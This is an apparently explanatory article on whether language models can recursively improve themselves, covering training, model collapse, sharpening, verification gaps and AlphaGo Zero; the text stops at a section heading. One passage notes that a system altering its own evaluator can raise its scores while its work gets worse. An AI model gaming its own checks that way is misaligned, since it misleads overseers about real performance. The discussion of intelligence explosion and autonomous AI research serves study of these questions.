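# Can Large Language Models Improve Themselves? Recursive Self-Improvement in Narrow and General AI

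## What self-improvement means for a language model

Recursive self-improvement is improvement by an AI system that also makes the system better at producing the next improvement. Writers on AI have discussed the idea since the 1960s, but for most of that time no machine could attempt it. It became practical to consider with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models can now write software and run experiments, which is how people build language models. If a model could make itself or its successors more capable without human help, and each gain made the next one easier, AI could keep advancing with little human input. If each gain also came faster than the last, the result would be runaway improvement, which many writers call an intelligence explosion.

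People who argue about whether language models can improve themselves often mean different things by "self" and "without human help". The differences are easier to see with some knowledge of how a language model is built.

### How developers train and deploy a model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. To write a reply, the software around the network picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

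Training sets the weights. The largest stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives the usual penalty as −log p(token | preceding text), summed over the tokens in a passage. With logarithms to base 2, a token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 1 bit to the penalty, and a token to which it gave one in a thousand adds about 10. An automatic procedure adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A model lowers the penalty by matching its training text, most of which people wrote, whether or not that text is true or useful.

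Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio describes the form of reinforcement learning behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics (Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The model works on a problem whose answer a program can mark right or wrong, and further training reinforces the kind of text that led to right answers. Someone has to supply the problem and a way of marking it, but not a worked solution.

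Once training ends, the developer copies the model's weights onto servers, and every user gets the same fixed weights. A conversation changes the network's input but not its weights. According to a Manning textbook, prompting can steer a model's behaviour but "is not true learning". When an assistant seems to remember a user from last week, it is usually because software saved notes and pasted them into the new prompt.

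Developers freeze a model's weights because they can then test one fixed version before release, and because further training on new material can damage old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. But the weights don't have to stay frozen. In test-time training, a program adjusts them during use, in response to the current question or session. The start-up Noeri, quoted in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes most present AI as "trained once and then frozen" and wants to build systems that keep learning after release.

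### What there is to improve

An AI system has several parts that it, or somebody, could make better.

| Target | What changes | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | The text of the reply | Until the task ends |
| The scaffold | Prompts, tools, memory and other software around the model | Until the next edit |
| The weights | The numbers inside the network | As long as that model, or a copy, is in use |
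| The evaluator | The test or judge that decides what counts as better | As long as the test or judge stays in use |
| The research process | The methods by which people or machines make new models | Into every model that those methods produce |

A chatbot that rereads its draft and corrects a sum has improved an answer, while an agent that rewrites its own instructions after a failure has improved its scaffold, the software in which the model runs. The second is the most concrete case of a system "rewriting itself", because the scaffold is ordinary software that the agent can open and edit. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, observes that much of what looks like self-improvement by a model is improvement of the scaffold.

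The evaluator differs from the other items in the table because without one, nothing determines whether a change is an improvement. It may be a proof checker, a set of software tests, a second model acting as judge, or a human grader. A system that changes its own evaluator also changes what counts as "better", so its scores can rise while its work gets worse.

Chen and colleagues sort their papers by what is being improved and by how much humans are involved. They count 393 papers on improvement during use, a group that includes answers, scaffolds and test-time training. Another 340 cover training on a model's own data or rewards, 318 cover evaluators, 139 cover the automation of AI research, and the remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety. Human involvement falls into three categories. In the first, a person reviews each change, as an engineer does with code that an AI suggests. In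 the second, software scores the changes automatically while people audit the results and decide what to release. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers fall in the middle category.

Those counts show where researchers work, but they are poor evidence of what succeeds. The totals partly reflect the search terms, one person sorted the papers, and 74% of the papers date from 2026. The counts include work inside AI companies only when the companies publish it.

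### Two senses of "without human intervention"

The survey's second axis measures human review. A system could run without human review, or any other human labour, and still be checked against something outside itself. Zenil and colleagues build much of their argument on the difference between two senses of "without human intervention". In the first, nobody writes examples, marks answers or starts training runs. In the second, no outside check remains, and the model's own judgments determine what counts as better.

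A system can learn without human-written material and still be checked by something outside itself. A Go program that learns by playing itself needs no human games, but the rules still determine who won. When a model invents its own theorems and submits its proofs to a proof checker, the checker can reject an invalid step however confident the model was. When a program rewrites code for speed, a timer can measure whether the new code is faster. Conversely, a team could spend months of hard work training a model on its own unfiltered output without any outside check.

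On this view, losing the independent check is more dangerous than losing human involvement. Zenil and colleagues are pessimistic only about processes in which the same family of models both supplies the examples and judges them, which is a closed loop in the strict sense. Chen and colleagues use "closed loop" more broadly, for any system without human review. An agent that edits its own code overnight and keeps only the versions that pass an independent set of tests is therefore closed by Chen's definition but open by Zenil's.

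Human judgement does come in at the start, since people wrote the rules of Go and the tests for the code. But writing a rule once differs from marking every answer, because it takes about the same effort whether the program then plays a thousand games or a billion. Somebody still has to choose the check, which is much easier for some tasks than for others.

A narrow AI system performs one task with a fixed measure of success, such as winning at Go. A general system performs many kinds of task, including some with no agreed measure of success, such as deciding which scientific question deserves a year's work. For a general system, the test of success may have to improve along with the model. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a machine that investigates an unfamiliar physical process. It must decide what to measure and which instruments to build, so it helps construct the tests that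 could prove it wrong.

### Good's argument

The classic case for an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that most later writers date to 1965, needed only a few lines for it. With the unstated parts filled in, it goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
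2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer of machines than the people who built it, and could design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine would be a better designer still, so the process repeats, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. Step 4 requires each machine to be better at designing machines, but the argument does not establish how much better. The gains could shrink from one generation to the next until progress levelled off. The argument also starts from a machine that already beats everyone at everything, so it does not directly cover a model that writes excellent code but chooses research questions badly.

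Its lasting contribution is the condition in step 4, that the improver must itself improve. Suppose an AI system finds a way to make weather forecasts 10% more accurate. That doesn't make the system any better at finding improvements. Suppose instead that it finds a way to train language models with half the computation. The same computers can then run twice as many training experiments, so the next discovery may come sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", made the same distinction. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that he meant growth in a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to better performance at its tasks.

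Most existing systems fall short of that standard. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reviews 45 self-improving systems and finds that the part that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program, so "nothing improves the loop". In 69% of the systems, the target is something a machine can check, such as passing a test suite or matching an answer key.

The "self" that improves may be a company's research department, because Good's condition does not require a single program that edits its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the feedback can run through a whole research organisation, with AI agents, people, automated tests and computers all contributing.

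### What companies and researchers mean by the term

People use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean very different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company is not there yet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree, from "progress toward RSI" to "full RSI". OpenAI reports having an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The programmer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI's article never spells out "RSI", and defines it as "when AI systems help train their successors" (Willison (2026)).

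Recursive self-improvement began some time ago under a definition as loose as Willison's. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times). Elon Musk described his company's Grok models in similar terms, but conceded that the process was not fully automatic. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind also define the term broadly in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), as any process in which AI contributes to its own research and development, and they judge that weak forms are already running. They count better code and chip designs, and also data, since a good solution that one model found with a lot of computation can be used to train its successor. They also count division of labour among specialised agents,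 where the resources saved support further specialisation.

Chen and colleagues define open-ended recursive self-improvement as a process that changes both the system and the criteria or machinery for improving it, with no fixed external reference point. An AI that designed its successor without human help, but judged it by a test that never changed, would meet Anthropic's definition but not theirs.

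*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates two ideas that are often confused, autonomy (who selects and carries out the changes) and effectiveness (what the changes accomplish). A fully automatic process might accomplish nothing for years, while one with people at every step might speed up dramatically because the AI does most of the labour. News that AI now performs a large share of a company's research is evidence of autonomy, but it takes separate evidence to show that the models are getting better faster. The shift to autonomy may also be hard to date. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science for *Could AI ever build itself?* that responsibility may pass from humans to AI so gradually that no model is obviously the last one built by humans.

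### Two sceptical claims

Many doubters would say that language models cannot take part in self-improvement, however it is defined. Two of their claims can be tested.

One idea is that language models can't exceed human knowledge, because in pretraining they learn by matching human text. Genewein and colleagues list a more careful version among the possible obstacles to progress. Today's systems learn mainly from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form new ones from raw data. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has started a company with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us", in the words of Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

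The weaker form of the claim is that models deteriorate without a continuing supply of human writing. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) drew that lesson from Zenil's work, but it goes beyond what Zenil showed. The version that Web Directions quotes describes its impossibility result as "conditional rather than universal". According to the later paper, the outside information need not be human text and can come from a sensor reading or a failed experiment. The stronger form is that a model can never produce knowledge that humans didn't already have. This is already hard to defend, because Genewein and colleagues list AI proofs of open mathematical problems, but those proofs leave open how far such results extend beyond subjects with a proof checker.

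The other sceptical claim is that a language model cannot improve itself because something outside it must change its weights. Taken literally, this is true of ordinary training, where a separate program calculates and applies the changes. But an AI agent can write and run such a program. The claim is more convincing if it means that a person must still decide what to train on and whether to keep the result. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, extends the claim to the physical world. He told Live Science that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in real settings. Those conditions are reasonable for a machine that must manage entirely alone, but they are more than Good's argument requires. A model whose weights never changed could still satisfy step 4 by training a successor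 that was better at the same job.

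## Theory: what a model can gain from its own output

The simplest way for a language model to train a successor is to write a large amount of text for the successor to learn from. The text costs little, and the model can write as much of it as anyone wants. A few short mathematical results show what the successor can gain from this text. Most need only the pretraining loss and elementary probability.

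### Copying a predecessor

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the predecessor gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Call these probabilities Q, and call the successor's probabilities R. The successor trains on a very large sample of the predecessor's answers, with the usual penalty of −log R(answer). The average penalty then splits into two parts:

expected loss = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

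H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which measures how unpredictable the predecessor's answers are and does not depend on R. KL(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far R departs from Q. It is never negative and equals zero only when R = Q. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the best successor under this kind of training is an exact copy of its predecessor.

In the example, H(Q) is 0.88 bits, which is also the average penalty for a perfect copy. Suppose that A is the correct answer and that a better successor would give it 90% of the time. That successor's average penalty would be 1.10 bits, so training would push it back towards 70%. The numbers would be the same if A were false, because the penalty has no term for correctness.

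In practice, a successor will differ somewhat from its predecessor because samples are finite and training is imperfect, but nothing in the procedure makes the difference an improvement. If somebody filters the answers before training, the successor copies the filtered answers instead, and any gain comes from the filter.

### How resampling loses variety

Finite samples also tend to reduce a model's variety. One way to measure variety is the chance that two answers drawn independently from the model will differ, which is 1 − Σqᵢ², where qᵢ is the probability of answer i. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and the 70/30 model scores 0.42.

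Suppose we draw N answers from a model and use their observed frequencies as the next model's probabilities. Two answers drawn from the new model come from the same item in the sample with probability 1/N, in which case they must agree. Otherwise they are equivalent to two independent draws from the old model and differ as often as before. Expected variety, measured as the chance that two answers differ, is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/N in each generation.

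With N = 100, each generation loses 1% of its variety on average, and about 37% remains after 100 generations. Rare answers tend to disappear first. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100. If it is missing, the next model gives it zero probability, so it cannot come back. If N stays fixed, the process ends with a model that always gives the same answer. That answer may be wrong. In the 70/30 example, there is a 30% chance that the final model gives only B.

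The speed of the loss depends heavily on N. With a million samples per generation, a model loses only about 0.01% of its variety in 100 generations, so the formula on its own doesn't predict a rapid decline in large-scale training. But human language contains so many rare facts and phrasings that a sample of any size will miss some of them.

### How much outside data repairs the loss

Zenil and colleagues analyse what happens when each generation also learns from an outside source. Let P be the fixed distribution of the outside data, and let a_t be its share of the training mixture in generation t:

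Q_{t+1} = a_t P + (1 − a_t) Q_t

Subtracting P from both sides shows that each generation multiplies the model's distance from P by 1 − a_t, so the fraction of the initial error that remains is the product of these factors. Over many generations, this product approaches zero if the shares a_t add up to infinity and a positive number if their sum is finite, as long as no generation trains only on outside data.

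Suppose a_t = 1/(t+2), so that the outside share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on. The error is then multiplied by 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and most of the terms in the product cancel. After 100 generations only 1/101 of the initial error is left, although outside data make up only about 1% of the mixture by then. If instead a_t = 1/(t+2)², the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. Their product approaches one half, so at least half of the initial error remains however long the process runs. The outside share approaches zero in both cases, so the percentage of real data in any one generation is little help in predicting how much error will remain in the long run.

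This calculation leaves out sampling noise, which also vanishes if the sample size N_t grows fast enough that N_t × a_t increases without limit. The schedule a_t = 1/(t+2) and N_t = (t+2)² meets both conditions.

P also determines what the model learns to match. If P is human writing, training on the mixture brings the model back to human writing and no further. Going beyond P requires a signal that ranks some answers above others, which a mixture of samples doesn't contain.

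### The model-collapse experiments

Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguished two stages. In the early stage a model loses rare material, and in the late stage its output barely resembles the original data. They traced the decline to finite samples, networks that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. The resulting errors compound from one generation to the next.

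Their language experiment used Wikipedia articles and OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million weights. They reported the average penalty as perplexity. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were picking among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. The team then had the model write a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on it, and repeated the cycle. When none of the original articles were kept, the models lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" in the paper's words. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original articles, the decline was minor. Given a passage about medieval church towers to continue, the fifth generation produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages.

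The degraded models were still much better at the task than the model before fine-tuning. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations and so narrows the text before any training. The larger objection is that they discarded most or all of the original data at each generation, which a developer has little reason to do.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested that objection in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each generation of models write a new collection of equal size. Error on held-out stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. The larger training set explains only part of this difference, because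 models trained on an equally large but entirely synthetic collection still got worse, though more slowly.

The result fits the mixture calculation. If every generation adds a batch as large as the original, the original's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, which is the schedule under which the initial error disappears. The two processes differ because an accumulated collection also contains the output of every earlier model. However, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new batch replaces the last. If the batches accumulate, generation i adds only 1/i² as much error as the first, so the total never exceeds 1.65 times the error the first generation adds.

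In the same study, however, keeping the original data greatly slowed the decline of models that generated pictures of faces but did not stop it, and the pictures lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on a growing amount of synthetic data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. Another remedy is to add fresh real data at every round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists this and accumulation as the two main strategies.

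So collapse results from certain ways of handling data, and developers can avoid it. But these experiments could hardly have detected self-improvement, because they measured how well each model predicted text like the original collection. A model that wrote better stories than those in the collection would have scored worse.

### Why computation can add something to fixed data

A more general argument against self-improvement starts from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Let M be some unknown fact about the world, D the available data and B any background knowledge. The mutual information I(M; D, B) is the number of bits by which D and B together reduce uncertainty about M. If a procedure computes an output Y from D and B alone, perhaps with some random choices that have nothing to do with M, then

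I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

A language model cannot find out last night's football score by rereading its own essays. But it may still learn something from its own output, even though that output is computed from what the model already contains.

The further conclusion doesn't follow, because the inequality takes no account of the work needed to extract what the data contain. Zenil and colleagues give a simple example. A list has n positions, all holding 0 except for a single 1 in an unknown place. The whole list determines where the 1 is, which is log₂ n bits of information. A searcher who can inspect only b positions either finds the 1, with probability b/n, or is left with n − b positions that are all equally likely. The expected information gained is

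log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

For a list of 1,024 positions, the total is 10 bits. Inspecting one position yields about 0.01 bits on average, and inspecting half of them yields 5.5 bits. More computation made more of the information usable, even though the list didn't change and no information came from outside. Factoring a large number is similar. The number determines its prime factors, but finding them can take enormous effort.

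*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) tries to measure what a learner with limited computing power can get from data. It begins with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. A short description covers both the rules of chess and the learning method, so by classical measures the trained program contains almost no information beyond that. Yet it has megabytes of weights and plays at a superhuman level. Classical theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom the rules and the finished player are equivalent.

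Finzi and colleagues divide the information in a dataset into two parts, relative to a fixed computing budget. They look for the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and what it fails to predict. The length of the model is the data's epiplexity, the structure that a learner with that budget can absorb. The rest of the description is time-bounded entropy, which looks random to that learner. They roughly estimate epiplexity as the area under a model's training-loss curve above its final level. If the loss falls slowly and a long way, the model has absorbed a lot of structure, whereas a loss that drops at once or never moves indicates very little.

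They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of on-or-off cells that update by a fixed rule based on neighbouring cells. Language models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates. The models quickly mastered the simple pattern produced by rule 15 and could not predict the results of rule 30 at all. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly during training, because the rule produces moving shapes that a model can learn to track. All three datasets came from equally short programs and took the same computation to make, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn.

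Computation on fixed data can therefore produce material worth learning, but it can just as easily produce noise or trivia. Finzi and colleagues note that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not that structure helps with any particular task, so high epiplexity doesn't guarantee usefulness.

### Sharpening

A language model might improve by gaining easier access to knowledge it already contains. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. The model scores its own possible responses, and training shifts probability towards those with high scores. The sharpened model more reliably gives answers that the original gave only some of the time.

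Huang and colleagues mostly study the simplest score, the probability that the original model assigns to a complete response. A model can have trouble finding its own most probable response because it writes one token at a time. Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 0.6 or "B" with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely continuations follow "A", while one continuation follows "B" 90% of the time. A program that always takes the most likely next token starts with "A" and ends with a response of probability 0.06. The most probable response starts with "B" and has probability 0.36. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable one can be computationally intractable when responses are long.

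Formally, a model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it puts a probability of at least 1 − δ on the original model's most probable response. The number of samples needed to sharpen a model depends on coverage, which is how much probability the original model already gave to that response. If the response appears once in 20 attempts, finding it takes on the order of 20 samples, and if it appears once in a million, about a million. Huang and colleagues prove that any method based on drawing samples and reading off their probabilities has this kind of dependence on coverage in the worst case. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can need far fewer samples, though their proof requires the family of possible models to have a convenient mathematical structure.

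Sharpening does not conflict with the data-processing inequality, because the preferred response was already implicit in the original weights. Sharpening uses computation to bring that response out, but does not guarantee that it is correct.

In majority voting, a model answers a question many times and takes its most common final answer as the best one. If the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and its errors are spread over a dozen wrong answers at 5% each, then out of 1,000 attempts, about 400 will give the right answer and about 50 will give each wrong one. The right answer is therefore almost certain to win, and training the model on it would raise the success rate on that question from 40% to nearly 100%.

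The result is different if the model is still right in 40% of its attempts but another 50% share a single error, perhaps because the question contains a common trap. The error then receives about 500 votes on average, against 400 for the correct answer, and wins more than 99.9% of the time. Training on the winning answer makes the model wrong nearly every time. Its confidence rises equally in both cases, so an observer who sees only the votes cannot tell them apart.

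Voting also stops improving a model once training has made the winning answer nearly certain, because another vote on the same question returns the same winner. Used alone, voting can raise a model's accuracy only to the share of questions on which its most common answer was right before training.

In practice the gains were uneven. Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per question, kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability, and fine-tuned the model on those responses. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by about 19% relative to the answers it gave by always choosing the likeliest next token. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the rise was under 2%. The team had picked these cases because earlier tests looked promising. In some other cases, choosing among more responses reduced accuracy, either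 because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative or because the selection favoured short responses that skipped the reasoning.

### When a model judges better than it writes

Sharpening works only if a model's judgement of answers contains information that its ordinary output doesn't. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the generation-verification gap. A model writes many answers, judges each one, and discards those it rates poorly. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

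Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and when the model judges them it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right and 18 wrong, so accuracy among the kept answers is 64%, a gap of 24 points over the original 40%. If it accepts 80% of right and wrong answers alike, accuracy stays at 40% and the gap is zero. If it accepts its own common mistakes more often than its right answers, the gap is negative, and training on the kept answers makes the model worse.

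Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from open models of up to 72 billion weights, all from 2024 or earlier. The smallest models solved some mathematics problems but had no positive gap on them under almost every judging method. Under the more stable methods, the gap, adjusted for how much room each model had left to improve, grew with pretraining computation. When the researchers paired different models, the gap widened with a stronger judge but narrowed with a stronger writer, because better writers make subtler mistakes. A system that got better only at writing answers would therefore become less able to improve itself.

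The size of the gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions it stayed below one percentage point, even for a model that answered 41% of them correctly. On small sudoku puzzles only the largest models benefited, although checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. The smaller models evidently couldn't check grids reliably. A model with 72 billion weights solved about 9% of the puzzles, and about 26% of the solutions it kept were correct.

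Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, qualify the trivia result. They distinguish three kinds of gap between what a model can recognise and what it can produce: factual, computational (as in sudoku) and aesthetic (as in good writing). To study the factual kind, they trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a cure for a fictitious disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they could also still recognise correct statements after they had lost the ability to recall the answers. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real stock prices and basketball scores. They were better at recognition than recall for thinly documented events, but the difference disappeared for well-documented ones.

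The two studies are compatible because the answers being judged come from different sources. Davidson and colleagues mainly asked models to assess statements that somebody else provided. In Song's procedure, the model must produce the right answer itself before it can recognise it, and it may never produce the right answer for a half-learned fact. Davidson and colleagues also found that recognition can fail in a way that matters for self-training. After they taught a model a new answer to replace an old one, the model gave only the new answer but accepted both as true.

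Using a second model as the judge may not solve the problem if the two models make the same mistakes. Zenil and colleagues compared how 26 models from five families predicted sequences of digits. The models' departures from the expected patterns were more alike within a family (a correlation of 0.47) than between families (0.29). They describe the finding as exploratory, and predicting digits is very different from judging an essay or a research plan. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a model from the same family as the writer can serve as an outside check.

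Repeated rounds gave diminishing returns, as the voting example suggests. In Song's experiments, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. As their answers became less varied, the models became more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts.

### A simulation of closed and checked learning

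Zenil and colleagues compared learning with and without an outside check in a small simulation. A program had to identify which of 11,250 candidate rules was generating a sequence of 0s and 1s. It was tested on 48 hidden rules. For each, it saw the first eight bits and then received one more bit in each of 14 rounds. In the closed version, the new bit came from the rule the program currently ranked highest. In the other two versions, it came from the hidden rule, either at a random position or at the position where the program's top-ranked candidates differed most.

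| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Hidden rules identified | Agreement with own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's favourite rule | 54% | 2% | 100% |
| The hidden rule, random position | 99% | 88% | 100% |
| The hidden rule, most disputed position | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Random guessing would be about 50% accurate, so the closed program learned almost nothing about the hidden rules. Yet it stayed perfectly consistent with its own evidence throughout, as the successful programs did. The program that queried disputed positions also found the rule faster than the one that received random bits, taking about five rounds on average instead of about seven.

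The closed program's failure follows almost directly from the design, since it received no information about the hidden rule after the first eight bits. The design also made the task easy for the other two programs, because the correct rule was always on the list, the outside bits were never wrong, and each one revealed part of the answer. A proof checker or a set of software tests gives a language model much less information, usually just a verdict on an attempt the model had to produce itself. The simulation illustrates how a program can agree with itself and still be wrong, but it does not measure how much real models gain from a check.

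In a companion experiment, Zenil and colleagues increased the program's computation while keeping its data fixed at the first 16 bits of each sequence. Its predictions improved as it searched longer rules. At the largest search budget, averaging over all the rules that fitted the evidence correctly predicted 75% of the next 64 bits, compared with 54% for a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits. As before, the program had the advantage of searching a list that contained the answer.

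### What the theorems assume

The self-imitation result assumes unlimited samples, perfect training, and a successor that copies everything its predecessor produces. In practice, developers usually sample several answers and discard the bad ones, give the model tools or more time to think while it writes the training data, and often train a successor with a different design. Each choice changes the successor's target. The result still implies that an ideal successor will match the new target, but it does not show whether that target is better than the old one.

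The variety formula treats answers as unrelated items on a fixed list, so an item missing from one sample can never reappear. Neural networks generalise, and can give some probability to a sentence that was not in their training data. This may preserve variety that the formula counts as lost, but it can also introduce errors. Shumailov and colleagues found that later generations of the model sometimes produced text that the original model would never have written.

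The data-processing inequality limits what a model can find out about facts that its data leave open. It sets no useful limit on many of the abilities that matter for building better AI, such as proving theorems or writing faster programs. These consist largely of working out the consequences of known rules, where the limit is computation.

The ceiling on voting assumes that each question is independent. In practice, training on one problem changes a model's behaviour on others, so practice on easy problems might teach a method that also solves harder ones, including some where the model's usual answer was wrong. Song and colleagues accept that this could happen, but in their experiments the only extra gains came from models learning to present answers in the required format. The possibility remains open for larger models and longer training.

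These results also don't describe an improver that gets better at improving, which Good's argument requires. They contain no term for the effort needed to find the next improvement or for how that effort changes, so they can neither predict nor rule out runaway improvement. Zenil and colleagues say a system would count against their position if it learned only from its own output, with no independent evaluation or equivalent means of building and testing explanations, yet kept making externally confirmed discoveries across changing subjects.

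## Self-taught game programs and the difference between narrow and general tasks

The best-known program that learned from its own output is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It learned by self-play, or playing against copies of itself, without studying any human games, and it reached a superhuman level within days. It could improve because a search that looked ahead found better moves than its neural network did alone, and because the rules of Go determined who had won. A network that only imitated its own moves would not have improved.

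### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop that works like this:

1. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability p for every move, along with a value v, its forecast of the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Its weights start out random, so its first outputs are useless.
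2. A tree search tries out continuations. It runs 1,600 simulations per move, favouring moves with a high probability, a good average forecast or few earlier visits. Each simulation ends at a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and its forecast updates the averages along the path. The more often the search visits a move, the more likely the program is to play it.
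3. Both sides play this way until the game ends, and the rules give a result z of +1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π, each move's share of the search's visits, and v closer to z. The penalty is (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small term that discourages large weights.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B only 5%. The search starts by following A, but the positions a few moves later look bad, so it shifts more of its simulations to B. If B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, or 75%, training raises the network's probability for B from 5% towards 75%. The next search in a similar position begins with B.

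The second part of the penalty has the same form as the one that language models minimise in pretraining, but here the network learns to copy the search, which plays far better than the network alone. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the finished program rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. A network that was no stronger than the old one would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time.

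The team ran the loop twice. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. The second run used a larger network and produced 29 million games in 40 days.

| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
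| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Human examples were therefore unnecessary for learning to play Go well.

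### From Go to chess and shogi

A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, applied a simplified version of the method to all three games. Their program, AlphaZero, used the same network design for each. It dropped the 400-game test and the shortcuts that relied on the symmetry of a Go board.

AlphaZero trained for about 9 hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi (Japanese chess) and 13 days on Go, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. A single chip would have needed about five years to generate the chess games alone. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined only 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It won 91% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against the version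 of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

AlphaZero's learning method was general, at least across board games of this kind, but each trained program was narrow. The team trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so learning chess did not help AlphaZero learn shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in the blog article *AlphaZero* that systems which master one skill often fail on "even slightly modified tasks".

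### What stayed fixed

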